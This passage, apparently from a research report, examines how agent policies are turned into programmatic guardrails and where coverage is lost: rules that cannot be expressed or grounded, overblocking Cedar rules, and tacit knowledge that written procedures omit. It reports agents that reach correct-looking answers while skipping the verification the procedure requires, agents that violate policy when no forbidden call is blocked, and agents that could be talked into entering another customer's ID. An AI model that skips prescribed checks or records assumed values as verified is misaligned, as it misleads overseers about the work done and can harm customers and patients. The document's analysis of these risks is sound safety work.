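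Hong and colleagues automated most of the rule-writing to avoid favouring rules that are easy to enforce. GPT-5.2 drafted 50 rules from a description of the agent and its tools. An automated hazard analysis, which works backwards from possible harms, produced 5,138 more candidates. The researchers sampled, merged and split these until 38 remained, bringing the total to 88. The resulting policy is plausible, but no clinician reviewed it, so it may differ from one a hospital would adopt.

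| | Airline | In-car assistant | Medical records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences or rules | 120 | 18 | 88 | 226 |
| In scope | 51 | 18 | 57 | 126 |
| Enforceable by a program | 42 | 17 | 34 | 93 |
| Enforceable share of those in scope | 82% | 94% | 60% | 74% |

Out-of-scope sentences give information ("User's profile contains their email"), govern the surrounding system instead of the agent, or require something the medical agent's tools cannot do. Leaving them out makes sense but has a large effect, because the 93 enforceable requirements are only 41% of all 226 sentences.

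The 74% also applies to policies for agents with a fixed set of tools. In Datla and colleagues' governance documents, only 12% of rules could be tested from a system's inputs and outputs. The share was lowest for medical records, where mistakes could do the most harm.

### Six kinds of check

Hong and colleagues counted a requirement as enforceable if at least one of six kinds of check could enforce it.

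| Check | Example at an airline desk |
|---|---|
| API validation | Before cancelling a ticket, confirm that it belongs to this customer |
| Schema constraint | Reject any output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message |
| User confirmation | Have ordinary code, not the model, ask the customer to confirm |
| Response template | Show a fixed cancellation summary, not one the model writes |
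| Temporal logic | Block all other tools until the customer has logged in |
| Information flow | Keep other passengers' details from reaching the agent |

*Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents*, an earlier version of the study by Hong, She and colleagues, reports that API validation, which the refund gate uses, covers 61 of the 93 enforceable requirements by itself. The first four kinds in the table together cover 88 (95%). The other five, all from the medical policy, need temporal logic or information-flow control.

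Simple checks can cover this much of a policy partly because databases already store much of the relevant history. A booking record, for example, stores whether a passenger has flown as a current value, so a program can look it up without replaying past events.

Some of the checks still depend on information the agent supplies. Adding the checks gives six of the 16 airline tools extra arguments. The cancellation tool, for example, also takes the customer's ID and compares it with the ticket owner's. A customer who doesn't own the ticket could pass this check by persuading the agent to enter the owner's ID, unless another check ties the ID to a login.

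### Requirements that resisted

The 33 requirements that no check could enforce mostly fall into four groups. Some concern tone, such as a medical assistant remaining neutral. Others forbid the agent from inventing information. A third group prescribes steps in a conversation, such as asking for a customer's details before the trip details, where there may be no tool call to block. A fourth group requires common sense. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation "unless the user explicitly asks for it", which requires judging what counts as asking.

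Engineers can sometimes replace a requirement with a stricter or looser rule that a program can check. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A customer who writes "I want something for the six hours I lost" would get nothing. The agent could also offer compensation in conversation, which the original requirement forbids. A company that makes this substitution should count the original requirement as only partly covered.

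### Violations and task success

Hong and colleagues then ran agents with and without the checks.

| Agent and tasks | Runs with a violation, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, airline | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-5, airline | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-5, in-car assistant | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-5, medical records | 23% | 59% | 67% |

No run with the checks contained a violation, but this was guaranteed because the same checks defined what counted as a violation. CAR-bench's own compliance score, which partly relies on an LLM judge, is more independent evidence. It rose from 0.83 to 0.97.

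Task success rose in every row, but the gain was statistically significant only for the in-car and medical agents. GPT-5's airline gain was one task out of 50. The medical gain is indistinguishable from noise if the baseline is an agent that completed 64% of tasks using generic web-request tools. The results are good evidence that such checks need not reduce task success, but weaker evidence that they improve it. Hong and colleagues think agents benefited from error messages that explained why a call had failed.

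*LEANGUARD* reports a less favourable result for its 45 rules, which cover only the part of the three τ²-bench policies that tools can enforce. Across five Qwen models, no forbidden call got past the rules, but an LLM judge that considered the whole policy still found violations in 5.6% of runs, compared with 9.7% without the rules. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9%. When agents were told why a call was denied, it fell to 70.9%, which was not a significant drop. The judge's figures are approximate because it was one of the tested models and graded its own runs, but they suggest that agents can violate a policy even when no forbidden call gets through.

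### What a block rate measures

Hong and colleagues coded only 23 of the 34 enforceable rules in the 88-rule medical policy by hand. The benchmark already enforced one, and the other ten required medical knowledge that the team lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug. Mondl and colleagues used the same policy to test automatic translation. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the rules in Cedar, Cedar's own tools checked them for errors and contradictions, and another model compared them with the policy.

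They then replayed recorded runs against the Cedar rules. Among runs where the agent had already passed the hand-coded checks, the rules would have denied at least one call in 167 of 300 ordinary runs (55.7%) and 42 of 49 adversarial ones (85.7%). Mondl and colleagues interpret these denials as violations of the rest of the policy.

Another explanation is that the rules refuse almost every consequential action. Across all the conditions, the agent tried to write to a patient's record or place an order in 358 runs, and Cedar blocked it in 352 of them (98%). A single rule banning all writes would have blocked it in all 358. In the ordinary runs with hand-coded checks, Cedar blocked 85 of 86, although nobody had designed those tasks to provoke violations.

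Some of the blocked work was probably correct. Hong and colleagues' agent completed 67% of the 300 tasks with the checks on, or about 201. Only 150 tasks are pure retrieval, so many of the other successes may have included a write. The exact number is uncertain because some tasks call for an order only if a test result is old or abnormal.

A few rules account for most of the denials. Of the 2,758 denials, four rules out of 29 produced 53%:

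| What the rule requires | Denials |
|---|---|
| Restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before writing | 416 |
| Get confirmation of the content before writing | 416 |
| Stop after a tool error | 346 |
| Mark every service request "stat", meaning immediate | 280 |

The top two rules check the same flag, so one missing confirmation is counted twice. A recorded agent cannot respond to a denial, but a live agent could ask the user and try again, so a blocked recording does not necessarily mean a failed task. Mondl and colleagues did not measure task success.

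The third rule comes from an instruction to stop after an error, report it and propose safe next steps. The Cedar version blocks the next tool call, even if it is a corrected search. If only a successful call clears the error flag, the agent can never use a tool again. This would be the same kind of deadlock that NOMOS found in its compiled retail rules.

The "stat" rule isn't in the policy. The policy allows urgent priority only when the user has asked for it, and another Cedar rule enforces this. The "stat" rule refuses a routine referral marked "routine", and the other rule refuses one marked "stat" because the user didn't ask for urgency. The agent can get a routine referral through only by leaving the priority blank.

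Mondl and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 copy this rule and others from Hong and colleagues' server code, because the policy text did not contain them and a fair comparison needed them. Some of these rules are sensible, such as requiring a time on every measurement. Of the 39 prohibitions in the published Cedar files, 20 cite the server code and 19 cite the policy. Mondl and colleagues claim to cover substantially more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded rules did, but they do not report how many of the 88 requirements have a working Cedar rule. That number can't be inferred from the 19 prohibitions that cite the policy, because one Cedar rule can cover several requirements.

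Measuring success on ordinary tasks as well as blocked actions would reveal this kind of overblocking. In another of *LEANGUARD*'s tests, the agents had no write permission. The success rate fell from 57.9% to 5.9% for direct attacks, but also from 53.1% to 12.5% for ordinary tasks. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents in locked-down environments, adds a useful check of whether a known solution to each task still works under the policy. On 82 tasks that remained solvable under a strict policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was 79.3%, compared with 82.5% without the policy.

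### Expressing a rule and getting it right

A translation can fail because the formal language has no terms for a requirement, or because the translation uses the wrong terms. *AutoCedar* measures these two kinds of failure separately. Cedar rules can refer only to the types of users and resources, their attributes, and the actions that a schema declares.

In one example, a musician lets her band download the tracks of a new album. If the schema gives each user only a role, the rule `role == "band member"` lets members of every band download them. No later check can detect the mistake, because the schema cannot represent which band made the album. The AutoCedar system instead proposed a schema that links each track to its album, the album to its band, and the band to its members.

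The researchers tested the system on 316 access requests based on requirements for course registration, conference reviewing and medical records. Its schemas could express 270 of them (85.4%), and its policies decided 268 of those correctly (99.3%). Overall, it got 84.8% right, and nearly all its failures were requests the schemas could not express. When the same model wrote the schema and policy directly, the schema could express 80.1% of the requests, but the policy decided only 43.1% of those correctly, for 34.5% overall.

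A schema that can express more requests is not always better. On the medical requirements, the direct method's schema used broad categories, so it could express 189 of 208 requests, compared with 181 for AutoCedar's. The direct method decided only 51 of those 189 correctly.

The 99.3% refers to single requests, and a whole policy is harder to get right. In a separate test, the researchers supplied the schema and compared 200 policies with known correct versions. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the right requests in 178 cases (89%). Three runs did not finish, and the other 19 policies passed every formal check but were wrong because the system had misread the requirements before writing the policy. People can review the system's interpretation of the requirements one small piece at a time, but the researchers did not test how many errors reviewers would catch.

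### Reporting the losses

A company can show where its coverage goes by publishing five counts for each policy:

1. Total clauses in the document.
2. Clauses in scope, which require, forbid or permit something the agent does.
3. Expressible clauses, which the rule language and schema can state without changing the meaning.
4. Groundable clauses, for which the system has trustworthy data when it must decide.
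5. Correctly encoded clauses, whose rules give the right verdict on cases that someone else wrote.

Groundable clauses should be counted separately because a rule can look complete but depend on unreliable data. One of Mondl and colleagues' rules allows access to records only for patient care, but it checks this by reading a `purpose` field that the agent fills in. Correctness should also be counted separately. Another of their rules turns "retrieve only what's needed" into a limit of 50 records per query, which blocks a justified request for 60 and allows an unnecessary one for 40.

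Published studies supply parts of this chain. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the instruction files for coding agents in 64 software projects. Its categories differ somewhat from those of Hong and colleagues but fit roughly into the same rows.

| | Airline | Medical records | Coding instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total statements | 120 | 88 | 2,116 |
| In scope | 51 | 57 | 1,361 |
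| Expressible | 42 | 34 | 1,127 |
| Groundable with what was at hand | 42 | 24 | about 298 |
| Share of in-scope statements left | 82% | 42% | 22% |

The steep drop for coding instructions comes from sentences such as "run the full test suite before committing", which do not name the command that runs the tests. Zheng and colleagues found that 64.2% of the 1,127 checkable instructions needed information about the project, and 9.4% needed information about the current task. Someone can often find the missing command in the project's files, so some of these instructions can still be made checkable. The medical column stops at 24 because ten rules needed a medical expert. None of the columns has an independent count of how many clauses were encoded correctly.

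Suppose a hospital's policy has 250 clauses, of which 200 are in scope. The rule language can express 170 of these (85%), the hospital has reliable data for 136 of the 170 (80%), and engineers encode 119 of the 136 correctly (87.5%). The shares multiply:

0.85 × 0.80 × 0.875 = 0.595

Every step kept at least 80% of the clauses, but the hospital correctly enforces only 119 of its 200 in-scope requirements, or 59.5%. If it counted every rule that runs, it would report 136, or 68%, because that count includes 17 faulty rules.

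This calculation works only if each share is measured on the clauses that survived the previous step. Multiplying Hong and colleagues' 74% by AutoCedar's 99.3% would be meaningless because the figures describe different documents. The count must also include clauses for which a system produced nothing. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a language model got fewer than one in six of 372 access-control policies fully right, mostly because it produced no code for valid requirements. In a comparison limited to 77 policies for which it did write code, all of it compiled, because the model had attempted only the simpler policies.

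To test the last step, *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends scenarios written by independent authors and mutation tests, in which engineers deliberately alter or delete a rule to see whether any test fails. If they delete the allergy check and every test still passes, the tests could not have shown that the check worked.

A coverage percentage also gives every clause equal weight. A hospital could enforce 199 of its policy's 200 clauses and still lack the allergy check, so it should publish a list of the uncovered clauses and name the person or system responsible for each.

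## Ambiguity and tacit knowledge in written rules

A company can encode every clause of its policy and still end up with an agent that does things no experienced employee would do. This can happen because the wording is ambiguous, so two careful engineers would code it differently, or because the wording is clear but leaves out something that everyone in the trade knows. Omissions were more common than imprecise wording in the agent benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed.

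### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated open texture in 1958 with a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but Hart argued that the word "vehicle" does not determine whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. A ruling on bicycles would settle that case, but new cases keep arising, such as delivery robots. Lon Fuller replied with the example of a Second World War truck that local people want to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but keeping it out would not make people in the park safer.

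Suppose an agent controls the park's barrier, and engineers define `is_vehicle` using the national vehicle register. The agent will then let in an unregistered quad bike. If they use an image classifier instead, the agent may turn away a child in a pedal car. The engineers haven't misread the rule in either case, but they have had to decide what "vehicle" means, which was the council's job.

### Facts the drafter took for granted

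*Explainability by design* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a ban on running in a quiet area. Any reader knows that the ban doesn't apply to people who can't run, but a program can't infer that someone in a wheelchair is not running unless a coder has added that fact. A security robot that counted anyone moving faster than walking pace as a runner would reprimand people in electric wheelchairs.

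*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta et al., 2025) reproduces the patient registration procedure of UNT Health, a Texas clinic group. Staff must verify a patient's insurance at two separate steps, but the procedure doesn't explain how to verify it or why they should do so twice. An experienced clerk knows whom to contact, and probably knows that cover can lapse between the booking and the visit. An agent might find a policy number on file, record the insurance as verified and skip the second check as a duplicate, leaving the patient with the bill if the cover has lapsed.

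Such facts are easy to write down once someone notices they are missing. Clerks may not notice, because they have never had to read the procedure without already knowing these facts.

### Exceptions nobody wrote down

Most US police officers allow drivers 5 to 10 mph above the limit before considering a ticket, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that legislators wrote some laws with "implicit assumptions of leniency and discretion", and that perfect enforcement removes what those laws depended on. An agent that fined every driver at 56 mph in a 55 mph zone would apply the text correctly but enforce a much harsher law than drivers face now.

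Workplaces have unwritten exceptions to their written rules. Suppose a hospital requires a doctor's signature before the pharmacy releases a strong painkiller, but at night the pharmacist accepts a phone call from a doctor she knows, who signs in the morning. An agent that enforced the written rule would leave a patient in pain until morning. The exception's safety depends on the pharmacist recognizing the doctor's voice, so an agent that had learned only to accept phone calls might release the drug to any caller who sounded like a doctor.

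An organisation may also have good reasons not to write an exception down. If a police force published a tolerance of 10 mph, many drivers would treat it as the new limit.

### Skill that resists wording

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, summed up tacit knowledge in 1966 as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people recognise a friend's face among thousands but cannot explain how. Polanyi had earlier worked out that cyclists stay upright by steering, for a given angle of imbalance, along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Cyclists do not know this formula, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride.

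A clinic's policy might require the agent on its phone line to transfer any caller "in distress" to a nurse. A caller says he is fine but stops for breath in the middle of each sentence. An experienced nurse would hear at once that he is struggling to breathe, but an agent that reads only the transcript would miss this and book him a routine appointment.

Adding more sentences to the policy would help only a little, but examples might help more. Developers train face recognition software on examples instead of writing out the rules. Similarly, a clinic could train a classifier on recorded calls and use its output as a predicate in a gate. But nobody could check that predicate by reading it, and the gate would be only as reliable as the classifier. This is a practical form of the objection that professional duties require judgment.

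### Fifty-two programmers and one speed limit

Programmers can interpret even a speed limit in different ways, although both the limit and the car's speed are numbers. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* describes a 2013 experiment by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues. Working separately, 52 programmers each wrote a program that compared a car's recorded speed on an hour-long commute with the speed limit and issued mock tickets. The results ranged from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

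Much of the difference came from the instructions. *Can We Harness AI?* (Beyer, 2023) reports that the group told to implement the letter of the law issued 498 tickets for the 66-minute drive, while the group told to implement its intent issued one. The driver had rarely exceeded the limit, and never by more than 10 mph. The students overwhelmingly did not want such programs to monitor their own driving.

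The programmers had to decide whether a long run of readings above the limit was one offence or hundreds. The law had never needed to settle this, because an officer with a speed gun doesn't take continuous readings. They also had to decide how much tolerance to allow. Hills pushed the car over the limit even when its cruise control was set to the limit, which is a reason for some tolerance but does not determine how much.

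Ars Technica reports that other programmers received an oral briefing and a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed. Neither Ars Technica nor Beyer gives a ticket count for these programmers, so these accounts do not show how much the specification narrowed the spread. Whoever wrote the specification still had to answer the same questions, but they answered them once, in a document that a lawyer could read.

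*When logic lays down the law* (2018) describes the same problem in a regulation already in force. Software enforces the rules on tachographs, which record lorry drivers' time at the wheel. The rules are often unclear, so programmers decide what is legal. The paper calls for such texts to be as precise as mathematics, and considers making the algorithm itself the official law. That would settle what the law is in each case, but any bug would also be law until someone amended the algorithm.

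### Coders who agree and coders who are right

Two experiments measured how similarly people encode Australia's Copyright Act. In the earlier one, three experienced coders first worked alone. They then met to agree on a shared list of predicates, and each encoded more sections.

*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) compares those results with results from its own test of a more detailed method on eight law students in Dhaka, in two groups of four. Coders first build each predicate from a sentence pattern, such as subject, verb and object. They then mark obligations and permissions, set out the if-then structure, and finally write the logic. Both groups received training. The researchers monitored their work on the first few sections, and the groups did the rest independently.

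The table shows how much the encodings had in common. The "matched" columns give the figures after researchers had reconciled equivalent versions by hand.

| | Predicates | Predicates, matched | Rules | Rules, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier experiment, alone | 4.3% | 39.6% | 0% | 16.9% |
| Earlier experiment, after agreeing on predicates | 57.6% | 84.9% | 1.0% | 38.7% |
| 2025 experiment, independent | 46.8% | 58.2% | 18.1% | 37.5% |
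| 2025 experiment, monitored | 88.9% | 97.5% | 86.7% | 97.3% |

A shared vocabulary increased agreement on predicates much more than agreement on rules. In the earlier experiment, coders who had agreed on most of their terms still combined them differently. One coder put a right and its exception for computer programs into a single rule, while another used three rules. When they worked alone, they had also divided the text differently. The Act permits some copying for "research or study", which one coder treated as a single condition and another as two. An Australian court has considered research and study separately.

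The monitored groups' 97% agreement is high but hard to interpret, because the researchers who monitored both groups could have steered them towards the same reading. The monitored sections also differed from the independent ones. The fairest comparison is between people who worked without help on nearly the same sections, where matched agreement on rules rose from 16.9% to 37.5%. The detailed method probably helped, especially since the students were less experienced than the earlier coders and were not native English speakers, but they still disagreed on most of the rules.

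Two coders can also agree and both be wrong, or write rules that look different but give the same verdicts. Cristani and colleagues therefore tested the verdicts. They had 14 people, chosen from a group of 30 lawyers and non-lawyers, each encode seven Italian legal texts. Lawyers and non-lawyers then checked each other's work, and a reasoning program applied the rules to invented cases. About 6% of the results were wrong, and most of these errors were easy to correct. The researchers conclude that legal coding is reliable.

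This is encouraging, but the coders had passed two trial tasks before the experiment, and the same people encoded both the laws and the cases. The researchers expect the error rate to rise if different people do the two jobs, as would happen when an agent applies the rules in practice. Coding was also slow, at about two hours per page. At that rate, one person would need about 480 hours to encode the 436,000 characters of the Italian Criminal Code.

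The hardest disagreement concerned a man who poisons his brother after years of abuse. The homicide article sets life imprisonment for killings involving poison or premeditation. One participant argued that the abuse amounted to provocation, a mitigating circumstance for any crime, and could offset the poison but probably not the premeditation. A program containing only the homicide article could not have produced that argument. By contrast, everyone agreed that a telephone deal for a set of knives was a sale.

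### How SOP-Bench builds its procedures

Nandi and colleagues at Amazon designed SOP-Bench to test agents on standard operating procedures that assume tacit knowledge. The first version, from June 2025, has more than 1,800 tasks in ten areas, including hazardous goods, patient intake and aircraft inspection. The procedures are synthetic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took a one-line description of a job and a summary of its steps and produced a list of data fields, then the written procedure, the test data, and the tools the agent could call. People checked each stage.

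To make the task harder, the researchers then padded some procedures with background, side advice and outdated alternatives, and added tools that looked useful but weren't needed. Three domain experts rated each procedure's complexity from 1 to 10. The score averaged how hard the procedure was to understand, how ambiguous or dependent on implicit knowledge it was, and how much reasoning it took. Patient intake scored 4.33 and video annotation for self-driving cars 9.67. Because the score combines all three, it does not show how much a procedure depends on implicit knowledge.

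SOP-Bench's reviewers made sure that the logic behind every test case was unambiguous, so an agent can in principle work out each answer from the text, the data and the tools. The benchmark can therefore test whether an agent can follow a badly written document, but it can hardly test tacit knowledge such as the nurse's ability to hear breathlessness.

Two common agent designs completed 27% and 48% of the tasks in the benchmark's first version. When the agents had many more tools than they needed, they called a wrong one nearly every time. A later version has more than 2,000 tasks in 12 areas. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) says that human experts wrote the later version's procedures, and cites success rates of 72.4% for Claude 4 Opus and 63.3% for the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Both models now have much stronger successors.

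### Adding what the procedure left out

Schabert and Peters also measured the effect of filling the gaps. They rewrote the SOP-Bench procedures to name the exact tool and arguments for each step, give the thresholds for each decision and explain how to handle unusual cases. They also marked requirements with words such as MUST and SHOULD. DeepSeek V3.2 then attempted the tasks under four conditions. An answer counts as "grounded" if it is correct and the agent called at least half of the tools that the procedure required.

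| What the agent received | Correct | Correct and grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 60.8% | 60.6% |
| Original plus a description of the tools | 61.5% | 61.2% |
| Rewritten procedure | 82.6% | 78.4% |
| Rewritten procedure, one step at a time | 78.0% | 77.8% |

Connecting the missing details to the steps that needed them helped. The description of the tools added almost nothing, and early trials that only inserted words like MUST also had little effect. The 22-point gain may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers corrected their rewritten procedures after pilot runs on tasks they did not keep separate from the final test.

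The rewriting also put clear thresholds in the prompt, which sometimes let the model guess the result without doing the work. The share of correct answers that were ungrounded rose from 0.3% to 5.1%. The effect was largest in "know your business" tasks, where the agent vets a company. Across four models, the agent did none of the prescribed verification for between 31% and 49% of its correct answers on these tasks. A bank that looked only at final decisions would count these answers as successes, even though an agent that skips checks could later approve a company those checks would have caught.

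Delivering the procedure one step at a time cut ungrounded answers to between 0.2% and 0.3% of all runs for every model. A server gave the agent each instruction only after the agent reported on the previous one. Part of the drop follows from this design. The measure is also lenient, because it checks which tools the agent called but not their order or whether the agent used the results. When the researchers required the agent to call every expected tool, two of the stronger models followed the procedure slightly less often with step-by-step delivery than without it.

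The smallest model, Ministral 3 8B, gained 6.5 percentage points in grounded accuracy from this method. The three stronger models lost between 2.5 and 4.7 points in raw accuracy, partly because an agent that sees one step at a time cannot look ahead or make up for a mistake in the procedure.

### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers such as Erik Hollnagel distinguish work as imagined, which is how managers and procedure writers think a job happens, from work as done, which is how people actually do it. Conditions vary more than any procedure can anticipate, so workers adjust. Trade unions have long relied on this in work-to-rule protests, where employees follow every written instruction exactly and the service slows down or stops.

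In SOP-Bench's warehouse inspection tasks, a bug made the barcode comparison tool decide whether barcodes matched by whether the purchase order number was odd or even. An agent that followed the procedure got the wrong answer in 41% of cases. A warehouse worker would have looked at the label, noticed that the scanner was wrong and probably told a supervisor. Schabert and Peters dropped these tasks from their evaluation, but a company would have had to find the fault first. They cite research showing the same trade-off in human organisations, where strict checklists make work more consistent but leave workers less able to catch errors in the checklist.

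Actual practice can be worse than the written procedure. Employees skip checks that seem pointless because the last hundred turned up nothing. An outsider who sees only that practice differs from the text can't tell whether the workers have found a fault in the procedure or stopped doing something that matters.

### Asking the experts

Asking the people who have the missing knowledge is the obvious way to find it, and specific questions probably work better than general ones. When Nandi and colleagues had their model write a procedure without the list of data fields, it wrote an instruction for staff to calculate a smoking risk "using preferred methodology". With the list, which a domain expert had checked, the model's procedure included three categories, never, former and current. An interviewer who asks "what do you do next?" may get a vague answer like "using preferred methodology", but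 someone filling in a form with a blank for each field has to give the categories.

This is only one illustration, and the more precise version has its own flaw. A doctor would allow for the difference between a person who quit last week and one who quit 30 years ago, but a program would treat both as "former."

Cristani and colleagues suggest, but did not test, giving some members of a coding team the job of recording everyday facts from observation, such as that wheelchair users do not run. Observation should at least reveal habits that workers forget to mention or prefer not to admit. Neither method captures much of the kind of skill Polanyi described, and an expert pressed for a rule may invent one that sounds right. Engineers could test such a rule by checking whether it reproduces the expert's decisions in old cases.

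### Learning from logs

Logs record what happened, including steps that nobody would mention in an interview. Schabert and Peters used step-by-step records to find wrong tool names, conflicting data formats and incorrect branches in procedures for four areas. They repaired one defect in under a minute because the record showed which step had gone wrong. This is good evidence that logs help engineers find faults in procedures, though the faults were mostly technical, not gaps in professional knowledge.

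A log doesn't record why people did something. If a program learned speeding law from police records, it would classify driving at 60 mph in a 55 mph zone as legal. It would learn from a pharmacy's records that a signature can wait until morning, but not that the pharmacist allowed the delay because they knew the caller.

Schabert and Peters's own measure has a mild form of this weakness. For two areas with branching procedures, they could not determine the required tools from the text, so they counted a tool as expected if most successful runs on that task had used it. If most agents skipped a check and still got the right answer, the measure would no longer count that check as part of the procedure. A company that updated its rules from its agents' logs could lose safeguards in the same way, starting with those that rarely catch problems.

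### Letting a model fill the gaps

Language models are trained on a lot of text about hospitals, roads and warehouses, so they can often supply the facts that a rule's drafter assumed. Zin and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 to list such facts before translating each traffic rule, but the improvement over direct translation was too small to show that listing them helped.

The model's list included the statement that a solid white line separates opposing traffic. This was true of the road in question, but a solid white line can also mark the edge of the carriageway. An engineer who saved the statement as a general fact would have built a plausible error into every later rule that relied on it. As described earlier, reviewers rejected about half of the unwritten facts that GPT-4 proposed for care robots and similar systems. Newer models would probably do better, but a lower error rate may make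 reviewers less careful.

Asking a model to fill gaps while the agent is working is riskier than asking it in advance. An agent that lacks a patient's insurance status could check it or assume it, and an assumed value looks the same in the record as a verified one. A gate can guard against this by accepting the value only from the insurer's system. When a model supplies facts in advance, engineers can label each one as the model's assumption and keep it separate from the policy text, so that a reviewer knows which statements have no source.

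### Sending unclear cases to a person

Hartzog and colleagues make the most general case for keeping people involved. They divide law enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and propose that anyone who automates one of these should deliberately preserve human judgment and inefficiency in the others. For example, a camera might detect every speeding car while an officer decides which drivers to fine. They argue for designing systems this way but do not test how well human reviewers perform.

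Referral suits open texture best, since someone with authority has to make the decision anyway. Coders can prepare for it by marking the terms that need interpretation, as coders in the earlier copyright experiment did with an asterisk. The system then has to recognise which cases are unclear. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests a day, of which 50 are unclear, and its detector catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the clear ones. The reviewer receives 140 cases, 95 of them clear, and five unclear cases go through without review. After a few weeks of mostly routine referrals, the reviewer may start approving them without reading closely.

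The reviewer also needs the facts that make the case unusual. If the agent forwards a summary saying that the caller reports feeling fine, a nurse will probably agree with the Thursday booking. A recording would let her hear the caller's breathing.

The detector will also miss cases that look clear under the rules as coded. In the programs that issued 498 tickets, no ticket would have triggered a referral to an officer, because every reading was plainly above the limit.
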